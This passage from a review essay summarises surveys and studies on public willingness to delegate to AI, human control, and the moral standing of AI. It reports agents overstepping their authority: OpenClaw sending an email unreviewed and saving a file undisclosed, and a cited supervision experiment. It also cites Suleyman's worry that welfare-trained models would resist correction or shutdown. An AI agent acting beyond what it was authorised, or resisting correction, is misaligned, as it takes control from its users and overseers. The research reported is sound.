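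It is less clear how common this attitude is. Only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly mentioned approving, overriding or having the last word on what the AI did. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so others may have taken it for granted. Trust ratings give some indirect support. On average, people trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43 out of 5) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and more than an AI alone (3.02).

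The preferred arrangement also depended on the task. Respondents asked for help or collaboration in 92 percent of answers about emotional distress, and asked the AI to act for them in 77 percent of answers about scheduling appointments. Some people were content to check afterwards. One wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof.

The participants were unusually comfortable with AI. All had used it, 54 percent used chatbots at least daily, and 62 percent had a positive attitude toward it. The general public would probably hand over less control. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* draws on discussions with more than a thousand people around the world. AI was already part of those people's daily lives, but they were cautious about letting it act independently on their behalf.

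### Roles for AI in 35 countries

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger 2023 online survey of 30,994 adults in 35 countries. Respondents agreed or disagreed with one statement about each of four roles. The percentages include people who agreed only "somewhat."

| Role | What respondents would do | Average across countries | Lowest and highest country |
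|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Use an AI for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% and 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Use a chatbot to talk through a minor problem | 60.6% | 33.0% and 85.9% |
| Teacher | Let an AI teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% and 77.4% |
| Doctor | Let an AI diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% and 71.3% |

The figure for companions may not show support for AI friendship, since "day-to-day tasks" could mean keeping a shopping list. If people had imagined a friend, lonely respondents should have been much keener on the idea, but loneliness made almost no difference. The two more popular statements were also about *using* an AI, while the two less popular ones were about *letting* it do something to the respondent or their child, so some of the gap may reflect how much control each statement implied rather than the AI's role.

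Wording might also explain why mental health came second here but last in Wheeler's survey. People who talk through a minor problem with a chatbot can ignore what it suggests. Wheeler asked respondents how much of a task such as journaling or dealing with emotional distress they would want an AI to do for them, which is a stranger request.

People willing to give an AI one of the four roles tended to be willing to give it the others, so there seems to be a general readiness to delegate as well as a preference for some tasks over others. The best predictor of willingness was trust in online information. The estimated chance of accepting an AI doctor rose from 30 percent among people with fairly low trust to 55 percent among those with fairly high trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues describe their trust scale inconsistently, however. They give 5 as complete trust and then add that higher scores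 mean lower trust. The second description, if correct, would reverse the finding.

In every role, women were less willing than men to accept AI. The gap was largest for doctors (35 percent of women and 49 percent of men, after adjustment for other factors) and smallest for companions (85 and 89 percent). The gap was about the same size among people with high and low trust, so a difference in trust does not explain it.

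Countries also differed by nearly 30 percentage points after similar adjustments. *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, a survey of nine countries by the polling company YouGov, shows that attitudes vary even among wealthy Western countries. People in these countries were more positive about AI's effect on healthcare than about its effect on jobs or the news media. This is compatible with the low support for AI doctors, because someone can welcome a program that helps their doctor read scans and still refuse to let it diagnose them alone.

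### Control as a public question

People can also want more control over AI in general, whatever they think about handing it a particular task. According to Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives*, a majority of Americans say they have little or no control over how AI is used in their lives. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which a majority wanted more of this control, and half were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Self-determination theory would predict this, because people rarely get to choose whether an employer or a bank uses AI on them.

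Most US adults also want the government to keep AI under human control. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 called this extremely or very important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted human control to be a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

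Agreement that human control of AI is important is not strong evidence of reluctance to delegate. Few people would call it unimportant, and "human control" could mean anything from an emergency off switch to a person approving every decision. Someone who lets an AI answer their email could sincerely agree that human control is important.

Questions about the pace of AI are more specific, but the answers depend on the options. In the same poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. In February, 5,119 adults had answered a similar question for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The results appear in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026): 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent about right and 2 percent too slowly, while 16 percent chose "not sure." Among people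 who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was:

63 / (100 − 16) = 75 percent

The two polls therefore look almost identical or 11 points apart, depending on how one counts unsure respondents. Comparing them cannot show whether concern changed between February and September.

The gap between the parties also varies from poll to poll. Labow reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A YouGov (2026) poll from a few months earlier found a smaller gap, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying so. Majorities of both parties thought this in both polls, which is a safer conclusion than any estimate of the gap.

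### The moral standing of AI

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series contains the most detailed surveys of the other attitude, concern for machines themselves. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation focused on digital minds, began the series in 2021. Its researchers ask US adults how much mind they see in various kinds of AI, how much they care about its treatment, what threat they think it poses and which policies they support. Many questions concern sentient AI, whether or not it exists yet. The researchers recruit people through Ipsos and other survey panels, match the samples to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, and register their predictions in advance. In 2021, the public saw more mind in AI and showed more moral concern for it than the researchers had predicted.

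*Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023, one in five people thought some AI was already sentient. Seventy-one percent agreed that sentient AI would deserve "to be treated with respect," and 38 percent supported legal rights for it. Sixty-nine percent also supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

Whether people say sentient AI already exists depends on how specific the question is. In one survey, 10 percent thought ChatGPT was sentient, half as many as thought some AI was sentient. People asked about AI in general may have imagined something more advanced than the chatbot they knew, such as a secret system in a laboratory or a robot from the news. Asking about "AI" as a single thing can hide such differences. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, describes a study by Ladak and others that compared how people see the minds and moral standing of 14 kinds of AI and 12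 other entities.

Support for moral standing also depends on what that standing would require. Far fewer people supported legal rights for machines than supported treating them with respect, possibly because respect might require only politeness, while legal rights could stop owners from selling their machines or switching them off.

Even the figure for a ban is approximate. It comes from a supplementary survey on AI safety, risk and regulation, in which the Sentience Institute questioned 1,099 adults between May and July 2023. In the main AIMS survey that year, support was 62 percent. The supplementary survey's questions about the dangers of AI may have made people more cautious.

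### Why people support both protection and a ban

Many people must want sentient AI to receive respect and also want nobody to build it. If the two percentages describe the same population, the smallest possible share that holds both views is:

71 + 69 − 100 = 40 percent

The true minimum could be slightly lower, because AIMS researchers usually exclude people with no opinion from such percentages. By the same reasoning, at least 7 percent support both legal rights and a ban.

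The two views are compatible because one is about whether to create a sentient machine and the other is about how to treat it once it exists. A person might want breeders to stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe and also think the dogs already born deserve good care. Some people may support a ban for the sake of the machines, like the person in Nääs's survey who compared owning a robot to owning a slave.

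Others may support a ban on sentient AI because they are afraid. Pauketat reports that people's views of AI risk, and their trust in the government, the AI industry and AI systems, help predict whether they favour measures such as banning the development of sentient AI. In the Corion experiments, too, support for bans was associated with perceived harm but did not consistently depend on sentience. This makes fear the better-supported explanation, though someone could have both motives. The simplest test would be to ask supporters of a ban what they want to prevent.

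People who support a ban on sentient AI can also want machines to do more. Nääs's respondents mostly wanted robots that could plan and reason but did not feel much. For them, a ban would rule out machines they did not want, and they could still delegate their travel bookings to machines without feelings.

### How the sample changes the answer

Experimenters who study attitudes toward AI often recruit participants through Prolific, as in the Corion experiments. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) examines how well Prolific users represent the public. In November and December 2024, the researchers gave the AIMS survey to their usual national sample of 1,099 adults and to 1,510 Prolific users recruited through the site's "Representative Sample" option.

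| | National sample | Prolific users |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AI exists | 17% | 11% |
| Are not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Believe that sentient AI is possible | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with an AI or robot | 29% | 64% |

The Prolific and national samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it. They were better educated, more liberal and less religious than the national sample, and had much more experience with AI. This experience may have made them more sceptical about machine minds and less afraid.

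The data do not support that explanation for machine minds. Across the two samples, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis estimated how much of each gap came from measured differences such as age, income, politics and exposure to AI. The average score for perceived mind was 45.61 in the national sample and 40.62 among Prolific users, a gap of 4.99. The measured differences accounted for −44.35 percent of it:

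−0.4435 × 4.99 ≈ −2.2

The minus sign means that, given their characteristics, Prolific users should have seen about 2.2 points more mind in AI than the national sample did. They saw 5 points less, so the analysis leaves about 7.2 points unexplained. For moral concern, the measured differences explained only about 4 percent of the gap. Researchers therefore cannot make a Prolific sample represent the national population by adjusting for education or experience with AI.

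If the national sample is closer to the truth, experiments on Prolific probably understate how much the public cares about AI and fears it. But matching a sample to the census on six characteristics does not guarantee that it is typical in other ways, as the Prolific sample shows. The national sample also scored higher on moral concern, caution about creating sentient AI and perceived threat. Its members may have felt more strongly on all three, or they may have been readier to agree with any statement they read, which would inflate support for both protection and a ban. Researchers could test this by giving some people the opposite statements, for example that sentient AI would not deserve respect, and checking whether agreement falls as much as it should.

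## What people do with machines already in use

Someone who lets a program run commands on a work computer, or gets into a car with no driver, has something to lose if the machine fails. How people use such machines is therefore useful evidence alongside their survey answers. But people choose whether to use the machines, so users may differ from non-users to begin with. They may also use a machine because it saves time, whether or not they trust it.

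### How much freedom developers give AI agents

Programmers seem to hand more work to AI agents than any other group. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the public interface to Anthropic's models.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Fifty-nine percent used agents at work, up from 31 percent in 2025, and daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent. But 63 percent rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60 percent blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. The 2025 and 2026 surveys did not follow the same people, so the rise in use is approximate. The share who used no AI also rose, from 14 to 21 percent, which could mean some people gave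 up on AI or that the second survey reached a different mix of people.

People who build software with agents seem to give them more freedom than other people say they would. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) describes a poll of technology newsletter readers in which 73 percent said that an agent on their work computer should only make suggestions. In a separate survey of AI engineers, 90 percent of the teams that used agents let them write data, though 65 percent required a human in the loop and only 25 percent gave them full autonomy. The two surveys covered different groups, so they do not show that people do what they say they would refuse. The newsletter poll was also voluntary, so its respondents may not represent even the newsletter's readers.

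The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage records for its coding agent Claude Code, new users let the agent work without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. People who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. However, experience may not have made anyone more trusting, because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it early.

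### Approval without review

When an agent asks for approval, a person stays in control only if they consider the request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected tools.

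Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review (61 and 67 percent). Those actions can do damage that never appears in the code, such as deleting data. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard of and how many requests they approved.

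Some people may approve an agent's actions because they can't keep up with reviewing them, rather than because they trust the agent. In the same survey, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code agents wrote, and 63 percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely practitioners checked an agent depended on time pressure as well as trust, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. They also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. This resembles cognitive surrender, except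 that people were accepting actions instead of answers.

How much autonomy an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the type of work. Wu and colleagues found that overall differences between developers explained about 28 percent of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2 percent. The type of work might matter more outside software, since all 11 activities were parts of the same job. Better performance alone would probably not persuade many of these developers to grant more autonomy. When the researchers asked what would, more than half of the responses called for agents that work within limits, that people can observe, or whose actions people can undo.

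### Regret over an email

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied what happens when an agent acts without checking first. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send emails. They completed five everyday tasks with made-up documents and a test email account, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

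| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 objected to this, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought a person should have reviewed it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret," which people feel when an agent does a task competently but goes further than they would have authorised.

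The students' trust did not simply fall as the stakes rose. Submitting the wrong assignment could have worse consequences than sending an awkward email, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want to approve actions that they cannot undo and that others will see. However, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them, even though they could delete it. People may dislike an undisclosed action even when it does no lasting harm.

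The email was also rated the least successful task, so part of the fall in trust may reflect a worse result. Task order may also have mattered, since it was the same for all the students. A version of OpenClaw that showed a draft first might have caused little regret. None of the students ruled out using the agent in future, and most said they would use it with the right safeguards. They therefore regretted the lack of a final check, which many survey respondents also want to keep, much more than they regretted delegating the work.

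### Experts who could silence their AI teammates

Unlike the students, who could not take back an email, players in a quiz tournament could stop an AI from acting again. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 matches involving 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents. Each team had up to three people and two agents. On some questions, any player or agent could interrupt with an answer while the moderator was still reading. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost the team five and barred it from that question.

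Between questions, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. The researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an agent answer independently. In one case, an agent was 90 percent confident that a question was about Willy Wonka when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Teams muted agents less often when the agents had recently been accurate, and more often on topics such as music, where AI did worse.

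Muting was usually sensible. Agents were wrong in 29.4 percent of their answers on these questions, compared with 20.0 percent for humans. If every wrong answer incurred the penalty, an average answer was worth:

- from an agent: 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5 ≈ 5.6 points
- from a human: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 5 = 7.0 points

An agent could therefore help when no human knew the answer, but hurt the team by interrupting before a human who did. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them active throughout.

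Players usually waited too long to mute their agents. Seventy-three percent of muting decisions came after the best moment and 18 percent came before it, though perfect timing would have required knowing the rest of the game. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, people rejected a model that would have earned them more money. The quiz players had better reason to lose faith in their agents, which were less accurate at this part of the game. Agents built on newer models might give players less reason to mute them.

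The same players readily took advice from AI. On other questions, they gave an initial answer, saw suggestions from both agents, including any they had muted, and then chose a final answer. When they had no initial answer or weren't confident in it, they adopted an AI's answer 96 percent of the time. Their initial answers were right 43 percent of the time, and their final answers 82 percent. This is clear evidence that experts can value a machine's answers without wanting it to act for them.

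In the final figures from Gor and colleagues, players missed 3.7 percent of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion, and AI misled them in 1.5 percent. But when one agent agreed with their wrong initial answer, they missed 60.7 percent of their opportunities. Players seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, even when the other agent was right.

### Robotaxi rides and fear of self-driving cars

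Robotaxis are probably the most visible case of people letting a machine make decisions that could kill them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, making it the company's busiest month in the state so far (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its service had reached 14 cities earlier that month (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

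Surveys suggest that most Americans would rather not ride in a self-driving car. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 6 in 10 US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13 percent would trust one. Kelley Blue Book adds that 53 percent would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports on a larger survey of 8,567 US adults, conducted in February and March 2026. About 25 percent would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, and 7 percent had already ridden in one.

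Heavy use can coexist with widespread fear because a small minority can take many rides. If each Waymo passenger in California took ten rides in September, about 153,000 people, less than half a percent of the state's population, produced the record.

Ridership also depends on where the cars operate. Batur and Pendyala found that 72 percent of people who had ridden in a self-driving car would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21 percent of those who had not. As shares of all US adults, this means:

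- have ridden and would feel comfortable: 0.07 × 0.72 ≈ 5 percent
- have ridden and would not say they felt comfortable: 0.07 × 0.28 ≈ 2 percent
- have never ridden but would feel comfortable: 0.93 × 0.21 ≈ 20 percent

About four in five people who are comfortable with robotaxis have not ridden in one, and many of them probably live in places without the service. The 2 percent who have ridden without being comfortable may have done so out of curiosity or because a robotaxi was the easiest way home.

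People who are already comfortable are more likely to ride, so the greater comfort of past riders doesn't prove that riding makes people comfortable. Past riders were more likely to be male, aged 25 to 44 and well educated, and these groups were more comfortable in general. To measure the effect of riding, researchers could offer free rides to randomly chosen people and compare them with a similar group that received no offer.

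Experience may reduce fear, but it does not seem to remove the wish for control. Three in four adults wanted to be able to take over a self-driving car if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in one wanted this as much as those who had not. Robotaxi passengers accept a ride without that ability, but they give up less control than people who would otherwise drive themselves, because someone else would be driving an ordinary taxi anyway.

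The public has not grown steadily more comfortable with robotaxis as they have become more common. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars fell over those years, while comfort with automated trains and subways rose. These results cover only licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation.

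Use can also change for reasons unrelated to passengers' attitudes. In November 2026, California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars entered work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A fall in freeway rides after the ban would not mean that passengers had become more afraid. The earlier rides also do not prove that the cars were safe enough to deserve passengers' trust.

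### The destruction of hitchBOT

Evidence about empathy outside the laboratory comes mostly from a few famous cases. One is hitchBOT, a talking robot that could not walk and relied on strangers to carry it. Fraser, Zeller and colleagues (2019), in *How do we feel when a robot dies?*, recount that it crossed Canada in 2014 and later travelled through Germany and the Netherlands. In August 2015, about two weeks into a trip across the United States, vandals in Philadelphia tore it apart.

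The attack is poor evidence that people are cruel to robots. A trip can survive hundreds of kind encounters but only one sufficiently violent one. Suppose that just 1 percent of the people who meet a robot would destroy it. If each encounter is independent, the probability that the robot survives 300 of them is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The robot would almost certainly come to a violent end, although 99 percent of people would have left it unharmed.

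The help hitchBOT received is not clear evidence of empathy either. Some drivers who stopped may have wanted a good story or a photograph with a famous robot. Many people expressed sadness or anger online after the attack, but they could have felt this way without thinking that the robot suffered. They could have been sorry for the researchers, disappointed that the journey was over or ashamed of what had happened in Philadelphia.

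### Grief for a lost chatbot

People can become much more attached to a chatbot they talk to every day. In 2023, the company behind the AI companion app Replika removed the app's erotic role-play feature. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. The more strongly users felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In further studies, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

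These results show that attachment to a chatbot can be deep, but not how common it is. People who download a companion app may already want a relationship with a chatbot, and those who form one are more likely to keep using the app. A person who mourns a companion may also miss the comfort, routine and shared history it provided without believing that the program lost anything.

The same question arises about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that many users found unusually warm. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days for paying subscribers, but finally withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

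In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human,"* Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts about the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. Some users had built their work around the model, and others saw it as a companion. Losing the ability to choose a model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. This fits the theory of reactance, in which people resist threats to their freedom. Part of the protest was therefore about control over a product and not about the model's welfare.

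The plea in Lai's title combines the two motives. "Don't kill" suggests concern for the model, while "still feels human" describes the user's experience. The motives would lead to different reactions if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o running for other people but barred its former users. Someone upset only about their own loss would feel no better, but someone who cared only about the model would have little reason to object. If a company instead deleted a model and gave users a replacement they could not tell apart from it, that should satisfy people who miss the conversations, but not people who think the original had an interest in continuing to exist.

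In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This might reassure someone who regards deletion as a kind of death, but it doesn't help users who can no longer talk to the model.

The protesters may have been a small minority of users. When OpenAI announced the final withdrawal, it said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because only paying subscribers could still select it. But ChatGPT has so many users that even a tiny share could produce many protest posts, so the number of posts is weak evidence of how the typical user felt.

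### A ban on cruelty to AI models

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective in November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. According to *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026), the ban covers only extreme cases. It does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research.

Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The argument for caution is that a narrow ban would not affect most users and could prevent serious harm if the models can suffer. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025, when it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

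Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, which would mean the ban protects nobody. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that he also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous," because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned that AI that merely seems conscious could lead people to campaign for its rights.

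The two sides therefore disagree about how likely models are to be capable of suffering and how harmful it would be to act as if they might be. Someone who shares Anthropic's uncertainty could still reject its policy if Suleyman is right about the danger to human control. That argument is stronger against training a model to value its own welfare than against a rule for users, since a company can ban cruel customers without teaching its models anything about welfare. But models learn from public text, so they might learn about the rule anyway. Researchers could test Suleyman's prediction by training otherwise identical models with and without lessons about welfare, then comparing how readily they accept correction or shutdown.

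The ban was a company's decision, so it is little evidence of whether its customers feel for the models. It also does not show that cruelty is common, because companies often prohibit rare behaviour. Even among people who spend hours abusing a chatbot, one may be certain that nothing is there to hurt, while another may enjoy the abuse because the chatbot seems to suffer.

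## Whether attitudes differ between generations

People aged 25 to 44 are more likely than others to have ridden in a self-driving car, but a single survey cannot show whether this is because of their age or their generation. The answer matters for predicting whether they will still accept such cars at 70.

### Why repeating a survey is not enough

Suppose researchers ask people born in 1976 and people born in 1996 whether they would let a program make an important decision for them, then ask both groups again ten years later.

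| Born in | Would delegate in 2016 | Would delegate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 40% (aged 40) | 45% (aged 50) |
| 1996 | 60% (aged 20) | 65% (aged 30) |

These figures fit a generational explanation in which people born in 1996 are permanently 20 points more willing to delegate than people born in 1976, age makes no difference, and everyone became 5 points more willing as programs improved between the surveys.

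Ageing could explain the survey results just as well. If people become one point less willing with each year of age, regardless of when they were born, a group that is 20 years older would be 20 points less willing. Between the surveys, each group would have lost 10 points by growing older and gained 15 because programs improved, for a net rise of 5.

Adding more groups does not help distinguish the generational explanation from the ageing one. Both predict that 75 percent of people born in 2006 will be willing in 2026, 10 points more than those born in 1996. The generational explanation attributes the gap to birth year, with each later year adding one point, while the ageing explanation attributes it to the ten-year difference in age.

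The problem is that age equals survey year minus birth year. Let *a*, *p* and *c* be the effects of one extra year of age, survey year and birth year. Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *p*, changes the predicted answer by:

k × (age − survey year + birth year) = k × 0 = 0

Every value of *k* therefore fits the data equally well. In the example, the generational explanation has a = 0, p = 0.5 and c = 1, and the ageing explanation has a = −1, p = 1.5 and c = 0.

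The two explanations still lead to different forecasts. If programs stopped improving in 2026, the generational explanation predicts that 65 percent of people born in 1996 would be willing to delegate at age 50, while the ageing explanation predicts 45 percent.

Surveying the same people repeatedly shows who changed their mind, but not whether they did so because they grew older or because the times changed. To separate the two, researchers have to make an assumption they cannot test with the survey data, such as a limit on how much ageing could plausibly matter. Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If every age group becomes warier of self-driving cars in the month after a fatal crash, ageing is too gradual to be the reason.

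### European views of robots since 2012

The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys included the same questions about robots in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, with a new sample each time. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analysed the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. The general view in the table combines answers to three questions, including whether robots are good for society. The other rows show how comfortable people felt about particular uses. All scales run from 0 to 9.

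| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot assisting them at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot performing surgery on them | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| A robot helping elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

People's general view of robots became less favourable (d = −0.21), and their comfort with robots at work fell more (d = −0.30), almost entirely after 2014. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news reports about robots taking jobs may have contributed. That would explain why people became less comfortable with robot co-workers but slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars.

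Younger people replacing older ones in the population can hardly explain the decline in the general view, because age made almost no difference to that view after the researchers adjusted for education, sex and employment. But the decline could also occur if people become more negative as they age and each new generation starts out more negative than the last. The two effects would cancel out in any single survey, but the average would still fall from one survey to the next.

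This explanation fails once the size of the effects is worked out. The general view fell by 0.41 points in five years, or 0.082 a year, so ageing would have to cost each person 0.082 points a year, or 4.1 points between 20 and 70. People aged 70 in 2017 gave an average of about 5.8. At 20 they would have given:

5.8 + 4.1 = 9.9

The highest possible score is 9. It is far more plausible that Europeans of all ages changed their minds, which is a period effect.

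The decline does not seem to have continued in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a Eurobarometer survey of 26,415 Europeans in 2024, found that 62 percent viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively and 32 percent negatively, almost the same as before. Since March 2017, the share who thought that robots and AI were good for society because they help people had fallen by 5 points, to 63 percent, and the share who expected them to destroy more jobs than they create had fallen by 8 points, to 66 percent. None of these questions was about how comfortable people would feel with a robot assisting them, so they don't show whether that comfort recovered after 2017.

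### American views of sentient AI since 2021

The AIMS surveys of US adults cover a shorter period, but it includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The table combines figures from the 2024 survey, reported by Pauketat and colleagues, with earlier figures from *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 58% | 62% | 66% |
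| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Have had a conversation with an AI or robot | 16% | 20% | 29% |

The share of people who had talked to an AI nearly doubled, but the share who thought sentient AI existed barely changed. People's ratings of how much mind current AI has were also about the same in 2024 (45.6 out of 100) as in the two earlier waves combined (46.2). Perceived threat rose from 4.52 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale.

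Most attitudes were stable between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between the survey's first two waves. People came to feel more threatened by AI, attributed more mind to it (especially a capacity for analytical thinking), and showed more concern for companion robots that resemble animals. There was no general rise in sympathy, however. The share who agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect went from 75 to 71 percent, which was not a significant change.

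Generational replacement is unlikely to explain the growing support for a ban. Older adults were slightly more in favour of bans on advanced AI than younger adults in 2023, so young people reaching adulthood should, if anything, have lowered support. Most of the increase probably came from adults who changed their minds. Some of it may be chance, because a difference between two samples of this size has a margin of error of about four points.

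### Willingness to delegate by age

In simple comparisons, younger people seem to view robots more favorably. euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on Autonomous Systems published by the EC* (2015) reports that 74 percent of young Europeans had a positive view of robots in the 2014 Eurobarometer. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports 64 percent for Europeans of all ages, down from 70 percent in 2012.

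Much of this gap may come from education. In the 2017 survey, older people had spent fewer years in education (the correlation between age and years of education was −0.43), and people with less education liked robots less. That is why the age difference in the general view of robots almost disappeared when Gnambs and Appel compared people with similar schooling. But earlier generations left school sooner, so adjusting for education may also remove part of a real difference between generations.

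For some tasks, age differences remained after the adjustment. The table shows the expected difference, on the 0-to-9 comfort scale, between two otherwise similar people 40 years apart in age.

| Task | Older person compared with younger |
|---|---|
| Robot performing surgery on them | +0.32 |
| Robot assisting them at work | −0.36 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | −0.68 |
| Robot helping elderly or infirm people | −0.72 |

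A 70-year-old would therefore be slightly more comfortable with a robot surgeon than a similar 30-year-old, but less comfortable in a driverless car. None of these age gaps is large. On all four tasks, women were 0.7 to 0.9 points less comfortable than men, a difference at least as large as that between people 40 years apart in age. Hüholt and Szech found no significant age difference in how much people preferred an AI to a human when delegating a choice between charities.

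Older people, who might one day use care robots, were less comfortable with them than younger people were. Yet Gnambs and Appel found that countries with older populations viewed robots somewhat more favourably. Where the share of people over 65 was 2.5 percentage points higher, general views of robots were 0.22 standard deviations more positive. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people in ageing societies welcome robots because there are too few young people to do the necessary work. If so, support for using robots could grow as a country's population ages, even if growing older doesn't make individuals more willing to use them.

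In 2024, younger Europeans were more positive than older ones about employers using digital technology, including AI, for tasks such as allocating work and assessing performance. But 74 percent of Europeans overall thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work.

### Trust, worry and perceived minds

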